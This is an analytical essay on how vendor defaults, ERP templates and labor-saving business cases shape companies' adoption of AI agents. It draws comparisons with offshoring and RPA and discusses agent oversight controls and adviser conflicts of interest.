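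According to Binance's *Security Incident Update*, the attacker used access gained through a compromised laptop to submit unauthorized withdrawals, and the company found no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The published accounts don't describe what the tool was allowed to do or whether anyone had to approve its actions, so we can't conclude that a human in the loop would have stopped the theft or that too much autonomy caused it. But an approval step offers little protection against someone who controls the approver's computer, and a human on the loop would have had four minutes to notice and react.

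McKinsey's safety guidance is more useful here than advice about where to put a reviewer. McKinsey compares agents to insiders, and so recommends narrow access rights, authenticated messages between agents, and environments that a company can isolate quickly. In one example, a compromised scheduling agent obtains patient records by pretending that a doctor asked for them. The public record doesn't show whether these measures would have protected Binance, but they address the right kind of failure.

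An equivalent attack on the manufacturer would probably begin with a supplier's bank details. The company could deny the agent permission to change them and have a clerk confirm every change by calling a number already on file. It could also ask its bank to enforce a daily limit on total payments that neither the agent nor the clerk can raise. This would cap the company's losses in a day even if an attacker controlled both the agent's and the clerk's accounts.

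## How software templates and default settings carry advice, from ERP to agent platforms

The pump manufacturer's payment limit has no effect until someone enters it in the software, which often comes with a value already in the field. A default setting is what software does unless the customer changes it. A template is a process with its steps, roles and approvals filled in. Both carry advice because the vendor has to decide what a typical customer should do before it meets the actual one.

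People seem to read defaults as advice. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they declined. Participation rose sharply, and many employees kept the default contribution rate and fund. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. An administrator who configures an agent is paid to think about the settings and may be less passive, though probably not if they also manage dozens of other systems.

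### How a routine became "best practice" in ERP

Companies used to decide how they wanted to work and then choose software to match, often rewriting large parts of it. ERP reversed the order, as Davenport argued in *Putting the Enterprise into the Enterprise System* (1998), and companies often had to change how they worked to fit the software. Vendors tried to build in the most effective ways of working, but customers had little say in which ways those were.

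According to van Stijn and Wensley, ERP suppliers, and sometimes consultants, took these practices mainly from companies that had already installed ERP. They wrote them into reference models, which are standard blueprints for a company's processes and data. The vendors compared these companies with one another, which is some evidence of quality, but the comparison would have left out a company that had organized its work differently and never bought ERP.

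Suppliers also had to make one product suit very different organizations. *University or universality on the establishment of the organisationally generic* compares two packages developed for universities and examines "generification strategies", in which suppliers configured their user communities as well as their software.

In a 2006 paper, Erica Wagner, Susan Scott and Robert Galliers described how an Ivy League university helped a vendor design an ERP package for higher education. The project's leaders wanted departments to spread their budgets over the year and compare spending with the plan, as many companies do. Staff who managed professors' research grants were used to subtracting money as soon as someone committed it, which showed how much was left to spend. The leaders' method went into the software as the best practice. Many departments resisted it after the launch, and the university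 had to accommodate the older method. Another university buying the package might have seen only a standard process, with no sign that anyone had objected to it.

SAP's R/3 package had more than 3,000 configuration tables, which let a company choose, for example, how to value its inventory. Dell spent more than a year going through them. But the vendor had written all the options, and they left out some common practices. Davenport describes a company that occasionally sent its most important customers goods already set aside for others, which its new system did not allow. Another had always tracked revenue by both product and region and now had to pick one. A company that disliked every option could rewrite the code or connect an older system to the package, but both took time and money and weakened the integration it was paying for.

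Outside consultants such as Accenture typically handled the setup, installation and customization of ERP software, which Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002), in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, put at about 60% of a project's cost. An integrator that had installed the package before could bring templates from earlier clients, and it had good reasons to advise against altering the software. Modified code takes longer to install and can break at the next upgrade, and the client may lose the vendor's support. Vendors likewise argued that the standard practices made configuration simpler and cheaper. An integrator paid by the hour could have earned more from customization, so its advice against it wasn't always self-serving.

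Some companies resisted the processes built into ERP packages. Compaq wrote its own forecasting and order-processing software because it expected to compete on those tasks, and it accepted a higher cost and looser integration. Air Products decided against a large ERP system because its existing systems were adequate and the expense might have forced it to raise prices. Other managers wanted the package because it was rigid. An executive at a semiconductor company told Davenport of a plan to use SAP as a "battering ram" to make the company's culture less autonomous. Such managers used the vendor's best practice as they might use a consultant's endorsement, to support changes they already wanted.

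Gosain (2004), in *Enterprise Information Systems as Objects and Carriers of Institutional Forces*, connects this history to the pressures DiMaggio and Powell described. A company may first buy an ERP system under pressure to resemble others. Once installed, the system passes the pressure on, because it commits the company to basic choices about how to organize its work. Employees come to take these choices for granted. A clerk who joins the manufacturer ten years later learns that an invoice "needs" two approvals and has no reason to suspect that someone at a software company picked the number. Gosain explains how templates could influence organizations through propositions for others to test, but does not measure how much they do.

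### Whether companies gained from ERP

Companies that installed ERP did not fall behind on average, which suggests that its built-in advice was not mostly bad. Some did badly. FoxMeyer Drug argued that its system helped drive it into bankruptcy, and other failed projects ended in lawsuits. But Hitt and colleagues used SAP's sales records to identify about 350 listed US companies that installed R/3 modules between 1986 and 1998, and found that they were 2.3% to 4.2% more productive than other listed companies, depending on the method. In a smaller sample that also allowed for how much computing equipment each company had, adopters were 1.7% to 2.7% more productive.

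Among adopters, productivity measured by value added was 3.6% higher during installation than before it, then fell by 4.7% after completion. The researchers could not distinguish the net change from zero. Their data included few years after completion, so the drop may have been temporary. The data also identified only SAP's customers as adopters, so some of the companies counted as non-adopters probably used a competitor's ERP, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. SAP supplied the data, and one of the three researchers, D.J. Wu, was a liaison to SAP's university alliance at the time.

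*Which Came First, IT or Productivity?* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2006), a later study that Wu worked on, deals better with cause and effect because it has separate dates for when 623 large US companies bought enterprise software and when they started using it. If successful companies simply had more money for software, performance should be linked to the purchase. For ERP, the researchers found no such link, but performance was higher once the system was in use. They concluded that using ERP caused the improvement. Differences between companies could still explain part of it, because a badly run company is more likely to abandon a project between the purchase and the launch.

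Neither study separates the value of the vendor's best practices from the value of putting all the company's data in one place. Autodesk, a design software company, took two weeks on average to deliver an order before it installed an enterprise system, and afterward it shipped 98% of orders within 24 hours. A shared database could account for much of that improvement even if some of the standard processes were mediocre. Judging the templates would require comparing companies that accepted them with similar companies that changed them. Hitt and colleagues come closest to this. They found that companies that installed all five groups of modules did slightly worse than those that left out only project management.

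### Close control while building an agent, less once it runs

Staufer and colleagues examined 30 AI agent products for the 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026. Twelve were chat applications, five were agents that operate a web browser or device, and thirteen were enterprise platforms on which companies build agents for their own work. The researchers recorded 45 facts about each product from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a second person checked every entry. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, and only four made substantive comments. They did not test how the agents behaved, and the results describe the products as of December 31, 2025.

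They coded autonomy using the five user roles proposed by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, from operator at level 1 to observer at level 5. Most products received a range of levels because their autonomy depends on the task and the settings. Chat assistants usually fell between levels 1 and 3, since they take a turn and wait for the next request. Browser agents reached levels 4 and 5.

Staufer and colleagues gave the enterprise platforms one rating for building an agent and another for running it. During design, a person typically sets the triggers, actions and limits on a visual canvas, and any AI help stays at levels 1 or 2. After launch, the agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. An event such as a new email or a changed database record starts it, and it carries out the task without human involvement. The researchers list six platforms in this group, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, Google Gemini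 Enterprise and IBM watsonx. The true number is probably higher, because the list omits HubSpot's Breeze, which they elsewhere place at level 5 when it starts automatically.

This split can mislead the people who approve a project. The manufacturer's finance chief may see a lot of human control when an employee builds an invoice agent step by step, but almost all of it comes before the first real invoice. Designing rules in advance is a legitimate form of control, and for routine payments it may work better than checks by a tired clerk. But the designer has to anticipate cases such as a supplier delivering ten pumps and billing for twelve.

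Twenty of the 30 products documented a way to pause or stop a running agent. Four products that run autonomously documented none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. To stop an agent that was paying duplicate invoices, the manufacturer might also have to halt the one that schedules deliveries.

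Ten products gave detailed records of the agent's actions and visible reasoning, and six gave only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users who reached a usage limit. The researchers often could not tell from public information whether a customer of an enterprise platform could inspect a single run. Some of these products may have controls that their vendors never described publicly, but a buyer comparing products before signing a contract lacks much of the same information. The manufacturer could ask each vendor to show how to stop one agent and retrieve the record of one payment.

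The platforms also leave much of the protection to the customer. Seven of the thirteen enterprise products described options for setting up guardrails but no way to run the agent in an isolated environment. An optional guardrail protects only customers who know it exists and turn it on. ERP vendors were criticized for making too many decisions for their customers. Customers of agent platforms may have the opposite problem, when the vendor leaves them a safety decision they don't know they have to make.

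### What happens if the customer changes nothing

HubSpot, which sells software for managing customer relationships, gives customers prompt templates for building Breeze agents. HubSpot writes the template text and leaves fields for the user to fill in, much as ERP customers filled in configuration tables. The Microsoft Payables Agent described earlier does a single job, so Microsoft could set more of the rules in advance.

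| | HubSpot Breeze, end of 2025 | Microsoft Payables Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the agent | A person, or an automatic trigger such as a data change | An incoming invoice |
| Approval of its actions | Required by default, but the customer can change this | Required before it posts any invoice |
| Approval when it starts automatically | It can run without approval | Still required |
| Limits on what it can change | Tool permissions and user roles | New supplier records stay blocked until a person unblocks them |
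| How to stop it | No documented control | An administrator can switch it off |

Both products have cautious defaults, which is evidence that vendors do not always set defaults to maximize autonomy. A customer that never opened the approval settings in Breeze would have kept a human in the loop for agents its employees start themselves.

What triggers an agent matters as much as its approval setting. Suppose the manufacturer's sales department builds a Breeze agent that corrects customer records. When an employee runs it, each correction waits for approval. A colleague then connects it to a background workflow that starts whenever an order changes. The agent may now correct records overnight without anyone's approval, although the colleague thought they were only changing its schedule. Breeze works mostly with a company's internal data and tools, which Staufer and colleagues regard as a natural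 limit on outside harm. But a wrong delivery address in an internal database can still send twelve pumps to the wrong city.

A default also differs from a fixed limit because customers can change it. HubSpot recommended approval by making it the default setting, which customers could turn off. Microsoft requires approval, so a finance department in a hurry can't remove it, but neither can a company let the agent post a €40 invoice without approval after a long and successful trial. If Microsoft makes some steps optional, as it intends to, the limit will become a default, and customers will have to decide whether to keep those steps.

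### Agents that arrive with software already in use

Organizations were unlikely to buy ERP by accident, since a typical installation cost about $15 million and took an average of 21 months, according to Hitt and colleagues. Bundling existed then too, as SAP's customers could add modules without paying another license fee. But they still had to install each module, which involved a budget and meetings where someone could object.

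Companies can get agents as features of software they already use. Ransbotham and colleagues warn that this leads organizations to start using agents before they have worked out how to manage them. Employees can try these agents on their own because the software is familiar and little new equipment is needed. The researchers did not measure how many of the adopters in their survey acquired agents this way, so the size of the effect is unknown.

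When a vendor bundles an agent with existing software, employees can start using it before the company sets a policy. At the manufacturer, a clerk might notice a new agent in the accounting software in March and try it on a few invoices. By June the whole department relies on it. When the finance chief has to write a policy on agents in September, the easiest option is to describe what the department already does, which largely follows the vendor's defaults. The company has then adopted the vendor's advice on autonomy without anyone presenting it as advice. It may also never compare the bundled agent with competing products, because it made no purchase that would have prompted a comparison.

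It also becomes harder to tell whether the agent helped. Aral and colleagues could study cause and effect because each company had a purchase date and a launch date, but a feature that spreads from one clerk to the next has neither. The manufacturer could create a launch date by counting errors and late payments for an ordinary month with the agent off, then turning it on for everyone at once.

Still, there are good reasons to bundle agents with existing software. A company can try an agent without committing $15 million and drop it if it disappoints. The agent may be able to use permissions and approval rules that the company set up years ago. At Ramp, for example, the AI features turn on automatically, but bills still go to the customer's own approvers. A small manufacturer with no IT department might never get a useful agent any other way, and it may be safer with a careful vendor's defaults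 than with rules it wrote hastily itself.

### Where the comparison with ERP fails

An ERP setting describes what the software will do. If the rule is to hold every invoice above €5,000, the system holds them all, and an auditor can verify this by reading the rule. An agent's settings often only set limits on what it may do. If an agent is told to consult a clerk about "significant" differences, it has to judge whether two missing pumps are significant, and it may judge differently when the same invoice arrives in another format. Ransbotham and colleagues compare agents to employees because a company owns an agent like a tool but has to supervise it for unpredictable results. Reading the settings is therefore a weaker check than it was for ERP, and the manufacturer needs to look at samples of what the agent did.

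The vendor can also change the agent while the settings stay the same. ERP customers usually knew when a major new version was coming, because moving to it was a project in itself. Dow Chemical spent seven years and close to half a billion dollars on a mainframe system before deciding to start again with a newer version. An agent's model can change with far less effort from the customer, possibly without the customer knowing. Nine of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index explicitly let users choose among models from different providers. HubSpot automatically chose which OpenAI model Breeze used.

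Suppose the manufacturer's agent sends an invoice to a clerk whenever its confidence score is below 90%. With the old model, this happens for 1,200 of 10,000 invoices. The vendor installs a new model that tends to produce higher scores, and the number falls to 400. The agent now handles 800 more invoices without review, but an administrator who checks the threshold still finds it at 90%. The change saves the company 800 reviews if the new model makes fewer mistakes, but if only the scores have risen, the company has lost a control without being told.

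Such a change could affect many companies at once. ERP had already put competitors on the same software, and by 1998 almost every company in the personal computer, semiconductor and petrochemical industries was installing R/3. Agents increase this concentration, since almost all the products in the Index depend on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Staufer and colleagues point out that a price increase, an outage or a decline in safety at one provider could affect every product built on its models. They add that the concentration also makes evaluation easier, because outside testers can focus on a few models.

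Much of the case for accepting an ERP vendor's template was that changing it required programmers and months of work. An employee can change an AI agent's instructions by writing a sentence, so a company with an unusual way of handling its suppliers has less reason to give it up. But the difficulty of changing ERP software also protected its controls, because nobody could quickly remove a second approval from the payment process. A company that wants the same protection for its invoice agent has to add it deliberately, for example by requiring a second person to approve any change to the agent's instructions, triggers or limits.

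## The labor-saving business case in offshoring, RPA and AI agents

The simplest argument for buying an invoice agent compares its price with the wages of the people who do the work now. This leaves out the cost of a second person to approve changes to the agent and a clerk to review its payments. Advisers made the same comparison for offshoring in the early 2000s and for RPA in the 2010s, so there is a record of what it tends to leave out.

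### One calculation, three replacements

The simple version multiplies the hours of work by the cost of an hour and subtracts the price of the replacement:

Saving = H·w − C

H is the number of hours a year, w is what an hour of an employee's work costs, and C is the price of the offshore team, the robots or the agents. A more careful version is:

Saving = p·H·w − C − X

Here p is the share of those hours that the company stops paying for, and X is the sum of the costs the simple version omits.

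Suppose the pump manufacturer employs ten clerks, each for 2,000 hours a year at $40 an hour, for a total of $800,000. Two of the replacement prices come from *Robotic Automation Emerges as a Threat to Traditional Low-Cost Outsourcing* (2012), by the analyst firm HfS Research. The firm estimated that a job costing $80,000 a year onshore would cost $30,000 offshore, and that a robot built with software from Blue Prism, an early RPA vendor, could do it for $15,000 or less. The other figures in the table are assumptions, including the price of $10,000 per job for agents.

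| | Offshore team | Software robots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current wages | $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Price of the replacement | $300,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| **Saving, simple version** | **$500,000** | **$650,000** | **$700,000** |
| Wages for work the replacement can't do | $0 | $240,000 | $160,000 |
| Coordination or maintenance | $130,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Review, errors and lost knowledge | $70,000 | $10,000 | $130,000 |
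| **Saving, careful version** | **$300,000** | **$310,000** | **$350,000** |

Agents save $200,000 more than offshoring in the simple version of the business case, but only $50,000 more in the careful version, where slightly different assumptions would make offshoring save more. Offshoring, RPA and agents are all still worth buying.

Offshoring, RPA and AI agents each have hidden costs. In their summary of research on offshored software projects, Larsen, Manning and Pedersen (2012) list extra work in specifying the task, transferring knowledge, controlling the provider and coordinating with it. A company can also lose knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which supplier always bills for freight separately. RPA robots need repairs when a screen changes, and people must handle the exceptions. AI agents need human review, as well as new tests whenever the model changes, and some of their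 errors will still get through.

The value of p depends on management as much as on technology. In a paper on why RPA projects fail, EY warned that employees "drift off" to other work unless the project includes a plan for releasing staff. If robots free 70% of each clerk's day but all ten clerks stay, the manufacturer saves no wages. It pays $250,000 a year for the robots and their upkeep and gets 14,000 hours of other work, at about $18 an hour. That work could be worth the price, but the board approved the project to save money on wages.

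The saving also depends on the starting point. If the manufacturer has already moved the work offshore, agents replace a team that costs $300,000, so even the simple version gives a saving of $200,000 rather than $700,000.

### What McKinsey and Forrester expected from offshoring

In 2003 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's economics research arm, estimated that the United States gained $1.14 for every dollar of service work its companies moved abroad. The estimate drew on companies that had already moved work to India. Bivens breaks down the figure in *Truth and consequences of offshoring*: companies saved 58 cents, extra exports brought in 5 cents, American-owned operations abroad sent home 4 cents, and displaced workers would earn the remaining 47 cents in new jobs.

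Without those new jobs, the total is only 67 cents. The conclusion that the country came out ahead therefore depended on displaced workers earning at least 33 cents in new jobs for each dollar moved offshore. Companies that offshored their accounts departments did not have to arrange or pay for those jobs.

Bivens, an economist at the partly union-funded Economic Policy Institute, objected that the companies in the data were those with the most to gain, so their results couldn't show what an average company would save. He also argued that the country would have to pay for the new imports with more exports than McKinsey had counted, and that workers lost 11 cents per dollar even on McKinsey's figures. He got the 11 cents by subtracting the workers' new earnings from the companies' savings, which is an odd way to measure lost wages because it leaves out what the workers earned before. If the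 whole dollar had been wages, the workers would have lost 53 cents.

Later research supports McKinsey's general view more than its exact figure. *Offshoring and the migration of jobs*, a research review from IZA World of Labor, concludes that offshoring has little net effect on domestic employment and pushes domestic workers toward more complex jobs. Lower costs let companies expand and hire. But even when total employment is stable, a bookkeeper who loses a job may not be able to get one of the new ones.

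The analyst firm Forrester made the best-known forecast of jobs lost to offshoring. According to *U.S. jobs exodus accelerating* (Amble, 2004), Forrester first predicted in November 2002 that 3.3 million US service jobs would move offshore by 2015. In 2004 it raised this to 3.4 million and increased its forecast for the end of 2005 by about 40%, from 588,000 to 830,000. The long-term forecast comes to roughly 260,000 jobs a year, a small share of an economy with well over 100 million jobs.

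Forrester's forecast of how many jobs would move is hard to check because no official count exists. Researchers have instead tested whether the occupations most exposed to offshoring shrank. In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of US jobs could go abroad and gave hundreds of occupations a risk score. *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) compared the scores with job growth in 414 occupations over the following decade and found no relationship. However, working from home had grown most in the occupations with the highest scores. Companies had apparently used the new technology more to let employees work from home than to replace them with people abroad.

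Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes a more detailed news report. Of 26 occupations that Blinder had called highly offshorable, 15 grew and 11 shrank, with a combined loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs. Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, which makes money when companies hire remote freelancers, so his optimistic conclusion suited his employer. His test also can't measure how fast these occupations would have grown without offshoring. Still, a loss of millions of jobs from these occupations would have been hard to miss.

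McKinsey Global Institute's *The emerging global labor market* estimated that 11% of the world's service jobs could in theory be done remotely, but that only about 1.1% of demand for service labor would go offshore by 2008. It attributed the gap mainly to barriers inside companies. Presenting the 11% as a forecast would overstate the projected offshoring tenfold. The same mistake is easy to make with estimates of how many tasks an AI agent could perform.

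### Whether the clients saved money

In 2005 Deloitte published a study of outsourcing (giving work to another company, at home or abroad). According to Deloitte's press release, reprinted by Finextra as *Outsourcing falling from favour with largest firms*, 70% of participants had had significant negative experiences and 44% saw no cost savings. More than half had paid extra for services they thought the contract included, and 62% needed more management effort than they had estimated. Nearly half had no standard method for evaluating the business case.

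The press release doesn't give the number of participants, but CRN's *Outsourcing Woes Trouble Leading Companies* reports that Deloitte had studied 25 large companies, so the 44% was about 11 of them. Deloitte also said that outsourcing could still be worthwhile with the right model and skilled people to manage the deals, which is the kind of help a consultancy sells.

Larsen and colleagues studied 531 offshoring projects at 183 American and European firms. In 52% of the projects, savings matched expectations. The average shortfall was 6.7 percentage points, so a firm that expected to cut costs by 30% would have cut them by about 23%. In 21% of projects, the shortfall was more than 10 points. These results suggest that Deloitte's 25 companies fared unusually badly, though the two studies measured different things.

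The researchers removed the few projects that beat expectations, which makes offshoring look worse in the data. But the average project was only about seven months old when the firm reported on it, and some costs, such as the loss of experienced staff, may take longer to appear.

Projects run by an outside provider fell short of expected savings by 7.9 points on average, compared with 5.3 for those a firm ran through its own foreign office. Actual savings were about the same, but firms had expected more from the outside providers. The researchers don't establish what raised those expectations, but the providers' sales pitches are an obvious candidate.

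Organizations may bring work back in-house even when outsourcing has met their expectations. Deloitte's *Global Outsourcing Survey 2024* covered more than 500 business and technology leaders, 70% of whom had taken back some outsourced work in the previous five years. Among those looking to take back more, 82% said their outsourced services met or exceeded expectations. Many wanted to control quality more closely or build their own skills.

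### The promise of a "digital workforce"

RPA entered the market as a cheaper kind of offshoring. HFS announced it in 2012 under the title *Greetings from Robotistan, outsourcing's cheapest new destination*. Robohub's *How robotics is changing the face of business process outsourcing* put the cost of a robot at about a ninth of a British or American worker's and a third of an offshore worker's. EY estimated it at 10% to 20% of an employee's cost in European countries. These estimates are close enough to suggest that the robots were cheap, but the pitch was wrong about how much of a job they could do.

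Deloitte called RPA robots a "digital workforce", a term it also applied to chatbots and algorithms. The phrase encourages managers to count robots as employees, although a robot that copies invoice totals between two systems does only one part of one clerk's job. Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?* reported that 53% of organizations in a 2017 survey with more than 400 responses had begun their RPA "journey", and predicted near-universal adoption within five years if the trend continued.

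Most of that 53% had barely begun, since it includes the 30% that had only investigated RPA or built a trial with up to five robots. Just 3% of the survey's 424 respondents, or about 13 organizations, had more than 50 robots, which Deloitte counted as operating at scale. They hoped robots would eventually provide 52% of their capacity. The chart showing that RPA met or exceeded expectations for compliance, quality and productivity is based on 32 answers.

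According to the survey, organizations that had deployed RPA recovered their costs in 11.5 months on average. That was longer than the 9.3 months that organizations running pilots expected, but few investments in office software pay back so quickly. The main disappointment was the time implementation took, which 63% said was longer than expected.

A year later, Deloitte's *The robots are waiting* reported that the share with more than 50 robots had risen from 3% to 4%. Deloitte attributed the slow progress to fragmented processes, unprepared IT departments and a lack of clear vision. It offered its Enterprise Automation Framework and a "Scaling Lab", and invited readers to speak to its team if they wanted more robots.

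EY wrote that it had seen 30% to 50% of initial RPA projects fail, but it did not define failure or say how many projects it had counted. Clients often called EY in after a first attempt had gone wrong, so it probably saw a higher share of failures than is typical. More usefully, EY explained why projects failed. Companies chose processes that were too complex, forgot about the computers the robots would run on, or assumed that someone with two days' training could build a reliable robot. Some tried to automate everything. EY advised starting with the easiest 70% of a process, because automating the rest could double the delivery time.

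### HFS and Gartner disagree about the customers

In 2017 a Gartner analyst, Fran Karamouzis, said that 96% of clients were getting real value from RPA, with satisfaction higher than she had seen in 17 years at the firm. HFS Research replied with a scornful blog post. HFS had just spent a day with 60 companies that were trying RPA, and only a handful were making real progress. From its wider research, it estimated that about half of RPA implementations were making some progress.

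The two firms may have been describing different customers. HFS suggested that Gartner had spoken to satisfied clients chosen by the vendors, and admitted that HFS itself tended to hear from companies in trouble. The firms were also using different standards. A company that saves $40,000 a year with three robots is getting real value, but it may still be disappointed if a consultant promised it a hundred robots.

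Two years later, HFS surveyed 355 operations leaders with support from KPMG, and 56% reported a positive experience with process automation, much closer to HFS's own estimate than to Gartner's. The article's title, *With 44% dissatisfaction, it's time to get real*, counts everyone else as dissatisfied, though some may have been neutral. HFS blamed vendors and consultants for promising too much, and wrote that the unhappiest customers had bought far more licenses than they could use.

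Most of the firms that reported RPA's problems also sold solutions to them. EY and Deloitte implemented robots, and KPMG advised on them. HFS sold research to buyers who were confused about RPA, and may have introduced some of them to it. The firms' diagnoses could still be right, and EY's list of mistakes would have helped even a company that never hired EY. But these firms had little reason to conclude that a client should stop at five robots, even though five may be the right number for a small finance department.

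RPA worked well for some large companies with many repetitive tasks. Mary Lacity, Leslie Willcocks and Andrew Craig reported in 2015 that the British mobile operator Telefónica O2 was using more than 160 robots to process 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, with a return of over 650% in three years. Deloitte said it had automated 50 accounting and reporting processes at a European bank and freed a quarter of the capacity of the teams involved.

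RPA vendors now sell agents. UiPath, one of the largest, launched a platform in 2025 that coordinates agents, robots and people, and its competitor Automation Anywhere sells "agentic process automation". The technical argument is reasonable, because agents can handle many of the exceptions that stopped the robots, and customers can keep using the robots they already bought for the routine work. The vendors can also sell agents to customers whose robots covered less of the work than they had hoped.

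### How disappointing results became a reason to buy agents

In its 2026 report with Genpact, HFS Research compared the benefits executives expected from generative AI in 2024 with those they had realized two years later. Genpact began as General Electric's back office in India and now sells AI services, so its history spans the periods of offshoring, RPA and AI agents.

| Benefit of generative AI | Expected in 2024 | Realized by 2026 |
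|---|---|---|
| Productivity and efficiency | 35% | 46% |
| Customer engagement and satisfaction | 30% | 36% |
| Competitive advantage | 31% | 24% |
| Better decisions and insights | 29% | 20% |
| Faster revenue growth and larger market share | 30% | 19% |
| Faster product development | 26% | 16% |
| Employee engagement and satisfaction | 19% | 6% |

More executives reported productivity gains than had expected them, so the labor-saving part of the case did better than forecast, while growth did worse. The comparison is rough because HFS surveyed 550 executives in 2024 and 545 in 2026 and doesn't say whether they were the same people. The percentages also show only how many executives named a benefit, not how large it was.

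HFS concludes that generative AI sped up tasks but left the way companies work largely unchanged, and that the hopes now placed on agents "reflect precisely what GenAI could not deliver". Deloitte had likewise treated the shortfall of RPA as an argument for the next technology when it advised companies struggling with fragmented processes to experiment with "cognitive" automation.

The argument could be correct, since an agent can settle a supplier's invoice and an assistant that only drafts emails can't. But the table contains no results from agents, and it fits other explanations equally well. Revenue growth may take longer than two years, or companies may not all be able to gain a competitive advantage from a tool their competitors also have. Even so, 71% of the executives expected agents to pay off faster than any earlier wave of technology, while 53% had no performance measures suited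 to autonomous systems.

HFS wants companies to stop judging agents mainly by productivity. It recommends "agent-native" measures, such as how many workflows an agent completes without escalating to a person. These would help a company see whether the agent takes over work, but they also make autonomy part of the definition of success. An invoice agent that never asks a clerk for help would score perfectly on that measure, even if it paid for all twelve pumps when only ten arrived. In the survey, just 14% of companies prioritized better accuracy or quality when they defined the return on agents. HFS also advises companies to separate the agent's contribution from the effects of redesigning the process or cleaning up the data at the same time, which would have improved any of the earlier business cases.

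### Klarna's customer service

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. The assistant could deal with refunds and returns as well as answer questions. Klarna said that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees and resolved requests in under two minutes instead of 11. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human staff and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. OpenAI published the story as an example for other customers.

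If all of the $40 million came from labor, that is about $57,000 for each of the 700 jobs. But the figure of 700 measured an amount of work, and Klarna had not dismissed 700 of its own employees. Outsourcing companies employed most of the people who answered its customers, so the assistant was competing for work that Klarna had mostly outsourced already.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was hiring people for customer service again. He said it had put too much weight on cost and quality had suffered. Klarna wanted customers always to be able to speak to a person, and began a trial with remote workers on flexible hours. Many headlines presented this as the failure of Klarna's AI.

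The assistant took on more work, however. In November 2025 Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved the company $60 million. Klarna had reason to look efficient, having listed its shares in New York two months earlier. But if its figures are even roughly right, the reversal corrected one part of the original calculation. The assistant could answer most questions cheaply, but the calculation had left out the value of having a person handle the rest.

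Klarna's experience with customer service is weaker evidence about invoice processing, where a company may not find out about an agent's mistakes. Customers who get a poor answer usually complain or ask again, but a supplier who has been overpaid may say nothing.

### What better models change

Agents are far more capable than they were when Klarna launched its assistant, so someone who rejects them today because RPA disappointed in 2017 would be using the wrong value of p. If the manufacturer's agents could take over 95% of the clerks' work instead of 80%, and fewer mistakes cut the cost of review and errors from $130,000 to $50,000, the saving in the careful version would rise from $350,000 to $550,000.

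The $60,000 for maintenance might not fall as much. Someone still has to connect the agent to the warehouse system, keep its permissions up to date and test each new model. The company also has to decide what the clerks will do next, and a better model doesn't make that decision easier.

The vendor may also take part of the gain. If it raised its price from $100,000 to $250,000 because the agents had become more useful, the manufacturer would keep only $50,000 of the extra $200,000. Competition between vendors could prevent this, but evidence from outsourcing suggests it might not. In Deloitte's 2024 survey, 49% of organizations whose providers used AI saw gains in efficiency, but only 26% saw the cost of the service fall. Fewer than half were asking for lower prices in return for the providers' higher productivity.

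As models improve, the salary of the clerk who approves payments becomes one of the largest costs left to cut. A board that relies on the simple version of the business case, which leaves out the cost of errors, will see a reason to remove approvals at every autonomy level.

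## Alliances, ownership stakes and fees that tie advisers to AI vendors

The adviser who prepares the business case may earn more if the board approves a larger project or removes approval steps. In 2026 several of the largest consultancies trained staff on the products of companies that make AI models, and some invested in those companies' service businesses. The AI labs also began to sell advice and installation themselves, competing with the same consultancies.

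### Alliances and sales tiers

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced multi-year partnerships with BCG, McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini. The four firms help clients deploy Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing agents. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), each firm pays for its own practice group and builds teams with OpenAI certification. In return, OpenAI provides technical resources, insight into its product plans and access to its product and research teams. BCG and McKinsey concentrate on strategy and reorganization, while Accenture and Capgemini also connect Frontier to the client's systems.

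The announcement doesn't mention any payment from OpenAI to the consultancies, which earn their fees from clients. Accenture is OpenAI's customer as well as its partner, and has begun equipping tens of thousands of its own staff with ChatGPT Enterprise.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini*, reported that the consultancies would help sell OpenAI's Frontier as well as install it. He expected tension with Salesforce, Microsoft and ServiceNow, which also sell agents and rely on the same consultancies to promote and install their software.

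The pump manufacturer could face this conflict if it used Microsoft's ERP software. The Payables Agent, with its required approval step, would take little work to install. A custom agent built on Frontier might take months of integration work and could have any payment limit the client chose. An integrator that recommended Microsoft's agent would give up most of that work. The custom agent might still be the better choice, for example because the Payables Agent can't match invoices to purchase orders.

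In announcing its alliance with OpenAI, McKinsey promises to get agents into secure, governed use "in weeks, not months". It cites its 2025 survey to show the need for the alliance, but the 62% of organizations it calls experimenters include the 23% already scaling agents. McKinsey also says its teams will create a "tight feedback loop" between client deployments and OpenAI to speed up research and product development. This could improve the product for everyone, but McKinsey doesn't specify what information it would pass on. A manufacturer, for example, should ask about this before letting an agent read its disputes with suppliers.

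OpenAI spends money on its advisers through a wider partner program that it added in June (OpenAI, 2026). The program has $150 million in funding and a goal of 300,000 certified consultants by the end of the year. The funding would come to $500 per consultant if it all went to training, but OpenAI's head of partnerships, Colleen Kapase, said in CRN's *OpenAI’s New Partner Network* that it would also support service delivery, offset costs and provide marketing funds.

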